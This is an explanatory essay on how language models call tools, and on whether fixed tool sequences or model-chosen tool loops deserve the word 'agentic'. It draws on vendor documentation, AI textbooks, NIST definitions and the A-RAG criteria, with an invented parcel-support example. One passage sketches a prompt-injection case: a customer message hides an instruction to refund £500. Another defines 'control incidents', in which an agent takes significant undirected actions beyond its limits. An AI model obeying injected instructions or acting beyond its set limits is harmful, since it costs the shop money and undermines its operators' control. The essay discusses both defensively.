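# Fixed tool sequences and model-chosen tools: when is a tool-using language model agentic?

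## How a language model calls tools, and who decides the next call

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. On its own it cannot look up today's exchange rate, read a company's order database or send an email. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are programs outside the model, such as a search engine, a database query or a calculator. They can then pass a tool's output back to the model.

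A programmer can connect a language model to tools in two ways. In a fixed workflow, the programmer decides in advance which tools run and in what order, so every request goes through the same steps. In model-directed tool choice, the programmer gives the model a list of tools, and the model's output determines, after each result, which tool runs next and when the work is finished. People who build and sell these systems use the word "agentic" for both, but they disagree about whether it fits fixed workflows. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what happens when a model "calls" a tool, because the model does less than the phrase suggests.

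### What the model does, and what the software around it does

A language model calls a tool by writing a request that other software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs and outputs look like, and the model produces a structured request for one of them. OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models* likewise warns developers that the API, the interface through which a program sends requests to its GPT models, does not execute the calls that come back, so the developer has to execute them.

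The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, processes its answers, runs the tools and keeps track of where the task stands.

Keeping track of the conversation matters because the model retains nothing from one request to the next. *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a blog tutorial from Educated Guesswork, shows this with a simple chatbot. The user tells it that his shirt is blue and then asks what colour his shirt is. The chatbot cannot answer because the second request contains only the second question. Each request therefore has to include the whole conversation so far. This includes tool calls and their results, since the model can't interpret a result of "25" without the earlier question about the temperature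 and the call that returned it.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a shop wants its support assistant to check on parcels. The developer first describes the tool in a schema, here written in JSON, a common text format for labelled data:

```json
{
  "name": "track_parcel",
  "description": "Returns the carrier's latest scan of a shipped parcel. Needs a tracking number, not an order number.",
  "parameters": {
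    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"tracking_number": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["tracking_number"]
  }
}
```

This description does not include the code that contacts the carrier. The model's only information about the tool is the description and, later, whatever the tool returns.

OpenAI's *Function calling* divides what follows into five steps. First, the harness sends the model the customer's message ("Where is parcel ZX81?") together with the schema. OpenAI's servers insert the schema into the system message, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, so a long list of tools takes up room in the model's input and adds to the bill. Second, the model replies with a call in place of a sentence:

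```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "track_parcel",
 "arguments": {"tracking_number": "ZX81"}}
```

Third, the harness recognises the reply as a call, finds the function of that name and runs it with those arguments. The carrier's system returns:

```json
{"status": "at depot", "since": "Tuesday"}
```

Fourth, the harness makes a second request containing everything so far plus this result. The result includes the identifier of its call, because a model may make several calls in one reply. Fifth, the model writes either an answer for the customer or another call, in which case the cycle repeats.

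At a lower level, a model's tool calls are only text. Arora (2025), in *What Makes Modern Day LLMs Agentic*, printed the raw input and output of Qwen3 0.6B, a very small open model. When he asked for the current temperature in Paris without supplying any tools, the model replied that it had no real-time data. He then added descriptions of two functions to the input, one for temperature and one for wind speed, and asked again. This time the model wrote a marker that opens a tool call, the name of the temperature function with "Paris" and "celsius" as its arguments, and a closing marker. Only the input had changed. Arora argues that the call is ordinary next-token prediction, following a pattern the model learned in training. His temperature function was a dummy that always returned 22, and the model reported 22°C.

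The wording of descriptions and results can therefore matter a good deal, at least with weak models. Educated Guesswork gave Mistral Small, a model of about 20 billion parameters, one tool that read a thermometer and another that turned on the heating. When the instruction was to use the right tool if the room was under 40 degrees, the model read the temperature and then turned the heating on. When the instruction was only to turn on the heat, the model read the temperature and then replied that it could not control physical devices, although the heating tool was in its list. It gave a similar reply after it had turned the heating on, because that version of the tool returned an empty string, which gave no sign that the call had worked. Educated Guesswork attributes these failures to the model's size and adds that results vary from run to run, so they are poor evidence about the strongest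 current models.

### Five decisions

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, put the process in a compact notation. Let *u* be the user's request and *D* the set of tool descriptions. The model, written π with parameters θ, produces a set of calls

C = {(τ₁, α₁), …, (τ_K, α_K)} ∼ π_θ( · | u, D)

in which each τ is a tool and each α the arguments for it. The harness runs them and obtains the results O = {τ₁(α₁), …, τ_K(α_K)}. These go back to the model, whose next output determines whether more calls follow. The process ends when the model treats the request as resolved or when it reaches a step limit that the developer set beforehand.

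Any system that uses tools has to settle five matters somewhere in this process:

- whether to call a tool at all;
- which tool to call;
- what arguments to give it;
- in what order the calls run, and so which of them can make use of earlier results;
- when to stop.

Saying that the model decides one of these means only that the system's next step depends on the text the model writes. A developer can leave just some of the five to the model, and in practice the division is often messy.

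The model may have to choose arguments that the user didn't give. In the thermometer experiment, the user asked for "the current temperature" without naming a room, but the schema required one. On some runs the model asked which room the user meant, and on others it filled in "living room". OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes every call conform to its schema. This would prevent a missing argument or a number where the schema requires text, but not "living room", which is a valid string. OpenAI advises developers to take such choices away from the model wherever the answer is already known. If the user has picked an order from a menu, the developer should drop the order number from the schema and have code supply it. If one function always follows another, the developer should merge the two. A system built on this advice can still let the model choose the tool, but code settles some of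 the arguments and part of the order of calls.

The model and the harness usually share control over stopping as well. In the loop that Anthropic recommends, the harness checks why the model's reply ended. If it ended in a tool call, the harness runs the tool and calls the model again. Otherwise the loop exits, whether the model finished its answer, refused, or reached its length limit. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and caps the number of rounds. If a task reaches the cap, it is returned marked as paused, and the developer's code must send it back for the work to continue.

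### The setting that frees or forces a call

Both companies let the developer control the first two decisions through a parameter named `tool_choice`. The options correspond closely:

| Effect on the next reply | OpenAI | Anthropic | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May call tools or not | `auto` | `auto` | whether, which, arguments |
| Must call some tool | `required` | `any` | which, arguments |
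| Must call one named tool | a named function | `tool` with a name | arguments |
| May not call any tool | `none` | `none` | the text of the reply |

The free setting is the default at both companies when a request includes tools. OpenAI also has an option that restricts the model to a subset of the listed tools. Because this option leaves the list unchanged, the developer can still get OpenAI's discount for cached input.

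The setting applies to a single request, so a developer can mix the options within one task, for example by forcing an order lookup at the start and leaving later choices to the model. A harness that required a call on every request would never receive a final answer, so it would need its own stopping rule.

Under `auto`, the developer can still influence the model's tool calls through tool descriptions and instructions. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool, including when the model should not use it. In its collection of code examples, Anthropic warns that Claude can call tools too readily. To reduce unnecessary calls, it gives a sample instruction to search the web only for questions the model cannot confidently answer from what it knows.

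To force a tool call, Anthropic's software writes the opening of the model's reply so that it can only continue as a tool call. The model then gives no explanation before the call, even if the developer asked for one, and skips the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. Anthropic reports that leaving out the explanation did not reduce performance in its tests. It suggests that developers who want to keep the reasoning use `auto` and explicitly tell the model to use the tool.

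On Anthropic's newest models, that suggestion is now almost a necessity. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 return an error when a request forces a call, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same restriction for those two models. Reasoning is always on in Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and a forced call skips reasoning, so the two features may be incompatible. An instruction under `auto` makes a call likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a developer who must be certain that a tool runs with these models has to run it from ordinary code and place the result in the model's input. Fixed workflows can continue unchanged because their order doesn't depend on the model writing a call.

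### Retrieval-augmented generation and the ReAct loop

The best-known fixed workflow, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), uses a single tool, which fetches documents from a collection to help the model answer. Van Duijn and colleagues trace its popularity to a handful of systems from 2020, including the one by Patrick Lewis and colleagues that gave the method its name. The developer first cuts the documents into short passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a search query, fetches candidate passages, ranks them, adds the best few to the model's input and asks for an answer based on them.

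In the traditional form, the system searches on every question and returns the same number of passages, whether or not the question needs any. According to the textbook, this "always-on" design is simpler to engineer but can hurt both efficiency and accuracy. The alternative is adaptive retrieval. Self-RAG, which Akari Asai and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a model to write a special marker in the middle of its answer when it needs evidence. The harness detects the marker, runs a search and adds the passages to the input. Self-Ask, from 2022, needs no such training. The model breaks a hard question into simpler ones, and the system searches for each in turn. The label "RAG" therefore doesn't specify who decides whether to search, which depends on the particular system.

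The usual pattern for model-directed choice among several tools takes its name from ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting". Lu and colleagues write one step of it as

[q_t, a_t] = π_θ( · | e_{1:t−1}, u)

where e_{1:t−1} is the record of all earlier actions and what came back from each, q_t is a short passage of reasoning and a_t is the next action. The model writes a thought and then a call, the harness runs the call and adds the result to the record, and the model writes its next thought with that result in view. This continues until it writes an answer where a call would have gone. In 2022 a developer had to coax the reasoning out with a carefully laid-out prompt. Many current models produce it unprompted, and for its reasoning models OpenAI requires the harness to send the reasoning back along with the tool results, so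 that the next step can build on it.

### A parcel-support system as a fixed workflow and as a loop

An invented example puts the two arrangements side by side. A shop's support system has three tools. Order lookup takes an order number and returns the order's status and, if the order has shipped, a tracking number. Carrier tracking takes a tracking number and returns the latest scan. Policy search looks through the shop's rules on delivery and refunds. The model's standing instructions also include the shop's opening hours. Three customers write in:

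1. "Where is order 4417?" The order is still in the warehouse.
2. "Order 5820 was due on Monday. Where is it, and can I have the postage back?" The order has shipped and is running late.
3. "Are you open on Saturday?"

In the fixed version the programmer has decided that all three tools run, in the order above, and that the model then writes a reply from the results. In the other version the model has the three descriptions, a ReAct loop and a free `tool_choice`. If both work as intended, the calls look like this:

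| Request | Fixed workflow | ReAct loop |
|---|---|---|
| 4417, not shipped | Order lookup: "packing", no tracking number. Carrier tracking: error. Policy search: general delivery rules. Reply. | Order lookup: "packing", no tracking number. Reply. |
| 5820, shipped | Order lookup: tracking number. Carrier tracking: at depot since Tuesday. Policy search: rule on late parcels. Reply. | Order lookup: tracking number. Carrier tracking: at depot since Tuesday. Policy search: rule on late parcels. Reply. |
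| Saturday opening | Order lookup: error. Carrier tracking: error. Policy search: unrelated passages. Reply. | Reply from the instructions. |

The fixed workflow makes nine tool calls and the loop makes four, but the loop makes more requests to the model. It returns to the model after every tool result, so it makes two requests for the first customer, four for the second and one for the third, or seven in all. The fixed workflow makes one request per customer to write the reply, and perhaps another to find the order number in the message, for a total of three to six. Which version is cheaper depends on what a tool call costs compared with a model request, and on the mix of customers. The loop's column also assumes that the model chooses its calls well. It might instead search the policies for Saturday's hours unnecessarily, or tell the second customer about refunds without looking up the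 rule.

In the fixed version, the model still writes every reply, which for the first customer means interpreting a tracking error that contains no information about the parcel. It may also fill in arguments. Customers type free text, and programmers commonly ask the model to extract the order number, such as "5820". For the Saturday message, the only correct answer is "none", but a model that must supply an order number may make one up, much as Mistral Small made up the living room. If the shop's website had a box for the order number, code could pass it straight to the lookup, and a programmer who followed OpenAI's advice on merging would then combine all three tools into one function, leaving the model only the reply to write.

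The programmer can also improve the fixed version without giving the model more control. One rule could skip carrier tracking when the lookup returns no tracking number, and another could skip all the tools when the message contains no order number. Each rule is a coded branch, a path that the programmer specifies in advance and the system takes depending on what it observes. With these two rules, the fixed version would handle all three requests much as the loop does, but the programmer would have to anticipate both cases.

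For order 5820, the logs of the two systems would show the same three calls in the same order. But if the carrier had answered that a neighbour signed for the parcel on Monday, the fixed workflow would still search the policies, while the model in the loop could skip that search and tell the customer to try next door.

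## The view that access to tools is enough

For order 5820, the fixed workflow and the ReAct loop made the same three calls, and both could have sent the customer the same reply. Someone who thinks access to tools is enough would call both systems agentic because each connects a language model to tools such as an order database or a payment system, regardless of whether a programmer or the model sets the order of the calls. Some established usage is this broad. Anthropic, for example, calls both arrangements "agentic systems", although it then distinguishes between them.

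Defenders of this view can cite older definitions of an agent, the effects tools have in the world, and how official bodies now use the term.

### Thermostats and clocks as agents

Researchers were arguing about what counts as an agent long before they had large language models. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared about ten definitions and then proposed their own. An autonomous agent, in their sense, meets these conditions:

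- it is part of an environment;
- it senses that environment and acts on it, over time;
- it does so "in pursuit of its own agenda", which a designer may have given it;
- its actions affect what it senses later.

Franklin and Graesser noticed that a thermostat meets every condition in their definition of an agent. It reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep the room near a set level, and the switching changes its next reading. They accepted this result because they wanted to define the broadest class of agents and leave others to narrow it.

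The standard AI textbook defines agents more broadly still. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) count anything as an agent if an observer can describe it as sensing its surroundings and acting on them through effectors, such as a robot's arm or a program's output. They count even a clock as an agent, though a degenerate one because it perceives nothing. An agent does not have to represent its goal, either. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, also counts the thermostat as an agent and describes its preferences as embedded in the device.

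On this view, a system that senses and acts towards a goal is an agent. A thermostat is an agent even though its designer wrote the rule it follows, so an agent need not choose its own rule. The fixed parcel workflow senses through its lookups and acts by sending a reply, with the goal of answering customers. It is therefore an agent, and so it is agentic, because "agentic" is simply the adjective for "agent". Franklin and Graesser's list of properties gives this some support, because they do not require every agent to be "flexible", which they explain as having actions that are not scripted.

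The argument applies to too many systems. Suppose the shop also runs a nightly script that finds parcels more than three days late in the order database and emails each customer a standard apology. The script contains no language model, but it takes in information and acts on it, so it is an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition. A language model without tools is an agent too, because Russell and Norvig include programs that only take typed input and display text on a screen. One of their examples is an English tutor that reads a student's words and prints exercises and corrections. Because the definition already covers a language model without tools, it cannot show that adding tools made the model an agent.

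Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if taking input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. They excluded their test case, a payroll program, because its output does not normally affect what it senses later and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again.

Both grounds seem to exclude the parcel workflow as well. Its three tools only read data, so telling one customer that a parcel is at the depot does not change what the next lookup returns. It runs once for each message and then waits. The nightly script is harder to classify. It also runs and stops, but if it marked each order "apology sent" and skipped those orders the following night, its actions would affect its later input. Franklin and Graesser raised a similar case about an IBM definition that required only "some degree of independence". They asked whether the definition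 would cover a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month, and left the question open.

Their spell checker example counts more directly against the access view. They say a spell checker that runs only on request is typically not an agent, but one that watched the user type and corrected mistakes on the fly might well be, although both have access to the same document. The thermostat qualifies because it runs continuously and responds to the results of its own switching. A fixed workflow can have any number of tools without running continuously or responding to the results of its own actions.

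Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, and they did not intend their definition to sort systems in this way. In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, they say that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that this would hardly help anyone understand it. The same is largely true of the fixed workflow, because one can already predict every tool call from the programmer's list.

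### What the designer knew in advance

Russell and Norvig treat autonomy as a separate property that an agent may have or lack. They illustrate it with a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. An ordinary clock would show the wrong time on arrival. If the manufacturer had known about the trip, it could have built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment. The clock would then behave successfully, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it has perceived.

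A fixed workflow is much like the preset clock. The programmer knew that customers who ask about parcels usually need the order record, the latest scan and the delivery rules, and built that sequence in. It works well for order 5820, the kind of case the programmer had in mind. For order 4417, which was still in the warehouse, the workflow ran carrier tracking without a tracking number. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that behaves similarly. The beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest entrance, and if someone takes the ball away, it still goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it.

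Coded branches let the workflow respond to what it observes, but on this account they add little autonomy. The later edition adds the example of the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and checks inside before pulling it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, even after dozens of interruptions. It responds to the moved caterpillar, but only with a step already in its plan. Russell and Norvig also consider an agent that looks up every action in a table with an entry for each possible history of percepts. They say it has no autonomy because its designer worked out all the actions beforehand.

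This standard is hard for the ReAct loop to meet too. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, and they expect a rational agent to learn. A language model in a loop uses the results of its calls within a task but normally retains nothing for the next one, and it looks up an order before tracking the parcel because of its training and instructions. The loop still has more autonomy than the workflow in choosing tools. The model could skip the policy search once a neighbour had signed for the parcel, although nobody had written a rule for neighbours. The fixed workflow also has some autonomy in what it writes, since the model composes the reply from whatever the tools returned.

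A defender of the access view can accept all of this. Russell and Norvig still call the preset clock an agent, so a fixed workflow can be an agent with very little autonomy. The dispute is then about whether "agentic" means being an agent or acting autonomously. "Autonomous" is ambiguous too. Russell and Norvig note in the 1995 edition that people also use it to mean something like "not under the immediate control of a human", which is weaker than their own sense. A workflow that answers customers overnight without supervision is autonomous in this everyday sense, but its choice of tools is not autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense.

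### The effects of a tool call

The argument from effects begins with the difference between writing about an action and causing it. A model without tools can write "I have refunded your postage", but no money moves unless somebody acts on the sentence. Suppose the shop adds a fourth tool, which pays refunds, and the system refunds £3.95 on order 5820. The customer receives the money whether the programmer put the refund at the end of a fixed sequence or the model called the tool in a loop. If the refund was a mistake, the money is equally hard to recover in either case. Defenders conclude that a word for AI systems whose output has direct consequences should cover both designs.

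The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has drawn roughly the same boundary. In January 2026, its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* invited comments on agent systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* had already sorted such systems by access in August 2025, after a workshop with about 140 experts. It classifies tools by whether they can only read or can also write, and by whether the system works in a trusted environment or an untrusted one, such as the open internet. RAG is its example of read-only access in a trusted environment, and a model that operates a computer with full write access in an untrusted environment is at the other extreme. Neither distinction depends on who sets the order of the tool calls.

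This argument supports the access view only for tools that change something outside the system. The shop's original three tools don't, and neither do the tools in a typical RAG system. Unless sending the reply counts as a change, the argument gives no reason to call either system agentic. Effects alone would support only the claim that access to *some* tools is enough.

It also applies to systems that contain no language model. If the shop let its nightly script pay refunds, a mistake in the script would cost just as much. It therefore makes sense to limit what the script can pay, keep a record and test it before use, and to do the same for a fixed workflow with a refund tool. The effects explain why a system needs care, but they don't show that anything in it chose what to do. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, one of the principles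 is to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try.

The premise needs a qualification as well. A particular refund has the same effect whoever ordered it, but the two systems differ in what else they might do. With four tools in a fixed order, there is one possible sequence of calls, and the programmer can inspect it before any customer writes in. A loop that may call any of the four tools, up to five times, has

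1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

possible sequences, counting the one with no calls and ignoring differences in the arguments. Most of them would never occur, but some might include two refunds on the same order, or a refund before any lookup. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), an industry body's reply to NIST's request, makes the general point that greater autonomy in decisions and tool use increases the potential scope and impact of security errors.

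The difference could matter for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Suppose a customer's message contains an instruction to refund £500. The attack could succeed even in the fixed workflow if the model fills in the amount. But the attacker could not make the model call a tool that the sequence leaves out, or call the refund tool ten times. In the loop, only the harness's limits would prevent that.

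### How US agencies define an AI agent

The argument from usage is that "agentic" means what people with some authority over the word use it to mean. Standards, contracts and security rules will tend to follow official definitions. If those definitions cover fixed workflows, fixed workflows are agentic for most practical purposes, even if a textbook suggests otherwise.

NIST began a programme of standards for agents in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes agents that work for hours, debug code, manage email and shop, but does not formally define the term. NIST (2026) had given a short definition earlier that month, when it asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise what they do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security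 Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA), gives a more detailed definition. It uses the term "SI agents" because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as Biometric Update explains.

| Document | How it describes an agent | Must the model choose its tools? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, workshop lessons, August 2025 | A system that perceives and acts, usually a general-purpose model in software that lets it use tools | No |
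| NIST, security request, January 2026 | At least one generative model, plus software that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions" | Suggested by "discretionary" |
| NIST, identity project, February 2026 | Software that uses data and algorithms "to autonomously perform tasks" | No |
| NIST, standards initiative, February 2026 | AI "capable of autonomous actions" | Not stated |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | A system that can "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal", with tools for discretionary actions | Suggested by "discretionary" |

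The identity project's definition is the most favourable to the access view, but it mentions neither language models nor tools. If "autonomously" has its everyday meaning, the definition also covers the shop's nightly script, so it has the same weakness as the textbook definition of an agent. The project's current page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is less permissive in tone. NIST associates agents there with "autonomous decision-making with limited human supervision", but does not say which decisions they must make.

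"Discretionary" is the most important word in the two fuller definitions. An action is discretionary if whoever takes it could have done otherwise. In a fixed workflow, the model has no such freedom over which tool runs, though it may have some over the arguments. The natural reading therefore supports the view that the model must choose its tools. Other readings are possible, since neither definition specifies how much discretion the model needs or whether discretion over arguments is enough. In the workshop document, NIST lists autonomy as one of seven ways to classify tools and explains it as the extent to which an agent can use discretion without the *user* intervening. A fixed workflow can run without user intervention because the programmer set the sequence of tools in advance.

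NIST's treatment of RAG is similarly unsettled. The workshop document gives RAG as an example of an agent system. Five months later, in the security request, NIST said it was not generally looking for comments on RAG systems "that are not orchestrated to act autonomously". That wording allows for RAG systems that do act autonomously, and it only limits which comments NIST wanted. Still, the security request gives less support than the workshop document for calling every RAG system agentic.

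NIST, NSA and CISA also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that break the limits set for it. The concept applies easily to a model-directed loop. It is hard to apply to the order of calls in a fixed workflow, because the programmer directed every call, although a model's inventing a refund amount might qualify.

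All of these documents come from US agencies, and most of them concern security. An agency concerned with security has reason to define "agent" broadly, since it would probably rather include a harmless system than miss a dangerous one. The documents show that a broad use of the term is respectable, and the loosest definitions cover fixed workflows. The more detailed definitions, however, lean towards requiring the model to choose its tools.

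### The model and the whole system

Defenders of the access view can reply that most of these objections are about what the model chooses, while "agentic" describes the whole system. Van Duijn and colleagues' definition of an agentic language model includes the harness, and NIST's fuller definitions apply to "agent systems" made up of a model and the software around it. The idea is old. Russell and Norvig write that an agent consists of a program and an architecture, meaning the computing device with its sensors and effectors. Franklin and Graesser add that an agent's subroutines need not be agents themselves. By the same reasoning, the shop's support system could be agentic even if its model only writes the replies.

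The word "agentic" can reasonably describe any system in which a language model has access to tools, and this use has practical advantages. It applies to the whole system, which is what a customer who receives a wrong refund deals with and what the shop is responsible for. The test is also easy to apply, because an auditor can see from a diagram whether a system contains a language model and tools, without studying how the model behaves.

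But it makes the model's contribution hard to identify. Suppose the shop replaced the language model in its fixed workflow with a template that reads "Your order is [status]. Latest scan: [scan]." The system would still run the same tools in the same order, taking in information and acting on it. If the whole system was agentic before the change because it sensed and acted, it is still agentic afterwards. A defender can exclude the template system by requiring a language model, much as NIST requires "at least one generative AI model", but only by stipulation, since the template system senses and acts just as well.

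The reply also doesn't answer Russell and Norvig's point about autonomy, which was already about whole systems. The preset clock lacks autonomy as a complete clock. In the same way, the programmer's prior knowledge fixes the order of the tools for the whole parcel system, including the harness. A buyer who hears that the system is agentic in this sense learns that it contains a language model and some tools, but still has to ask which calls, if any, depend on how the model interprets a customer's message.

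## The view that the model must choose tools from what it observes

On a stricter view, a language model is agentic only if it chooses the next tool itself, based on what the customer asked and what earlier calls returned. Whether the system is agentic at all therefore depends on the answer to the buyer's question about which calls depend on the model. People who take this view agree that the fixed parcel workflow connects a language model to three tools, but they deny that this makes the model agentic, because the programmer set the order of the calls before any customer wrote in.

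In *Agents or Workflows?*, Bouchard illustrates the view with a common design. A developer has a model write a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The developer's code sends the query to the database and passes the result back to the model, which writes the answer. The model doesn't choose whether to query the database, because the code always has it write a query. Many people call this an agent, but Bouchard regards it as an ordinary program that its developers made and control.

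### Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents

Bouchard takes his terms from an article that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. Anthropic's customers were using "agent" both for systems that work alone for long periods and for systems that follow set steps. The article keeps "agentic systems" as the name for all of these and divides them in two:

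- In a workflow, "predefined code paths" determine how the models and tools work together.
- In an agent, the model directs its own process and its own use of tools, and keeps control over how it accomplishes the task.

Anthropic adds that agents are typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". At each step an agent needs to find out what has happened, for example from a tool's result, to judge its progress. The fixed parcel system is a workflow in this sense, and the ReAct loop is an agent.

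But the workflow category is much wider than fixed sequences. Anthropic describes five patterns. Prompt chaining passes the output of each model call to the next. Parallelisation runs several calls at once and combines their outputs in code. Routing classifies each request and sends it down one of several paths. The orchestrator pattern uses a central model to work out the subtasks and hand them to other model calls. The evaluator pattern uses one model call to criticise another's work over several rounds, and in one example the evaluator decides whether to search further.

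The orchestrator and the evaluator both seem to decide what happens next based on what they observe. Anthropic does not explain why it counts them as workflows, but it is probably because the programmer has fixed the roles and the way work passes between them. If so, a workflow can still leave the model some real decisions, and the two definitions separate workflows from agents less sharply than they seem to.

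Other writers soon adopted the distinction. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) repeats the definition of an agent almost word for word. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the system, not the model, decides the execution order in a workflow. The software developer Simon Willison also liked the definitions. He writes in *Building effective agents*, his blog post on the article, that calling any model with tools an agent had never felt right to him.

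OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* similarly does not count an application as an agent if it includes a language model but does not use it to control how the work proceeds. Under the guide's definition, an agent picks its tools according to the current state of the work. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* calls this ability judgment and contrasts it with following set rules.

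These sources mostly define the noun "agent", not the adjective "agentic". Anthropic's article supports the distinction between workflows and agents, but it doesn't support the strict use of "agentic" because it applies the word to both. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) reverses the expected labels by defining agency as executing a given plan and autonomy as forming the plan, so predefined workflows have "high agency". Someone could accept every fact about how the two parcel systems work and still use "agentic" in either sense.

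Anthropic has not kept to one definition either. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses a strict one, describing an agent as a model that decides for itself how to achieve what users want, "rather than following a fixed script". Its example is a model that submits receipts from a business trip. When the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the model might ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy to look up the cap before trying again.

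Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had counted any AI system as an agent if it had tools that let it take actions. This was partly because Anthropic was studying almost a million tool calls from its customers' systems and could see each call only in isolation, with little information about the design of the system that made it. The strict definition can't be applied with only that information, because the fixed workflow and the loop can make identical calls, as they did for order 5820. Telling them apart requires reading the code or experimenting with the system.

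In its March 2026 reply to NIST's questions about agent security, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "AI agent" has no settled definition yet. For that reply, it used a middle-ground definition of agents as systems that can determine what actions to take and then take them.

### The three criteria in A-RAG

Researchers on retrieval have applied the strict view to the word "agentic" directly. Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A-RAG*, argue that existing RAG methods do one of two things. Some fetch passages in a single shot and add them to the model's input. Others lay down a workflow and prompt the model to carry it out step by step. Du and colleagues consider neither approach "truly agentic", and propose three criteria:

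1. **Autonomous strategy.** The model can choose and organise its general approach, including whether, when and how to search, break up the question, check an answer or plan again. A method fails if it holds the model to one preset workflow, or if outside rules, classifiers or evaluators make most of these decisions.
2. **Iterative execution.** The method can run for several rounds, and the number of rounds depends on intermediate results.
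3. **Interleaved tool use.** Each call depends on what earlier calls returned, as in ReAct. A fixed chain of tools that always runs in the same order fails.

The A-RAG system gives the model three tools. One finds passages that contain particular words, another finds passages with a similar meaning, and the third opens a passage in full. The two search tools return only short extracts, so the model has to decide which passages are worth reading in full. The model runs in a ReAct loop with one tool call per round. If it reaches the limit on rounds, the harness prompts it to answer with what it has.

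In an appendix, Du and colleagues grade A-RAG and 17 other methods:

| Method | Autonomous strategy | Iterative execution | Interleaved tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG, CRAG, RQ-RAG, RAPTOR, GraphRAG, LightRAG, MemoRAG, HippoRAG2, LinearRAG, FaithfulRAG | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Adaptive-RAG, FLARE, RA-ISF | Fails | Borderline | Borderline |
| IRCoT | Fails | Passes | Borderline |
| Self-RAG | Fails | Passes | Passes |
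| MA-RAG, RAGentA | Borderline | Passes | Borderline |
| A-RAG | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The ten methods in the first row include the always-on form of RAG, which the table calls naive. They also include some elaborate systems such as GraphRAG, which maps the people, places and other entities in a collection and the relations between them. But a preset algorithm still does the retrieving, so the model can't look further if the first passages are not enough.

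Fifteen of the 17 older methods fail the first criterion, and the other two, which divide the task among several model roles, are borderline. Self-RAG fails it even though its model decides when to search, but passes the other two criteria. Du and colleagues don't explain each grade, but they generally object that such methods fix the workflow at design time and the model cannot adapt its strategy to the task. Their standard therefore requires that the model be free to choose its approach to the problem as well as the next tool.

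A-RAG is the only method in the table that passes all three criteria, but this means little because Du and colleagues designed the system, wrote the criteria and awarded the grades. The table also leaves out some obvious rivals. Du and colleagues mention Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two methods that train models to use search through trial and reward, but do not grade either by name. They don't grade ReAct either, although A-RAG's loop follows it and a ReAct loop with a search tool seems to meet every criterion. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), lists both ReAct and A-RAG as representative agentic systems. The criteria are more useful than the grades, and their merit doesn't depend on A-RAG's test scores.

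### A fixed sequence and a policy

Mishra and colleagues define agentic RAG by its "control policy" and say that a retriever alone is not enough. A policy here is a rule that gives the next action for any situation the system might be in.

Let *u* be the customer's request, o_t the result of the t-th call and a_t the tool that runs at step t, with "reply" as one of the options. In the fixed parcel workflow,

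(a₁, a₂, a₃) = (order lookup, carrier tracking, policy search) for every u.

The programmer can write this line down before the shop opens. In the loop, the next tool comes from the model:

a_t ∼ π_θ( · | u, o₁, …, o_{t−1})

This again uses Lu and colleagues' notation, with the request and all results so far to the right of the bar. The sign ∼ means that the model's output can vary from run to run even when the request and results stay the same.

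The fixed workflow uses what it observes, since the tracking number it sends to the carrier comes from the order lookup. Its arguments therefore depend on earlier results, and only the order of its tools is constant.

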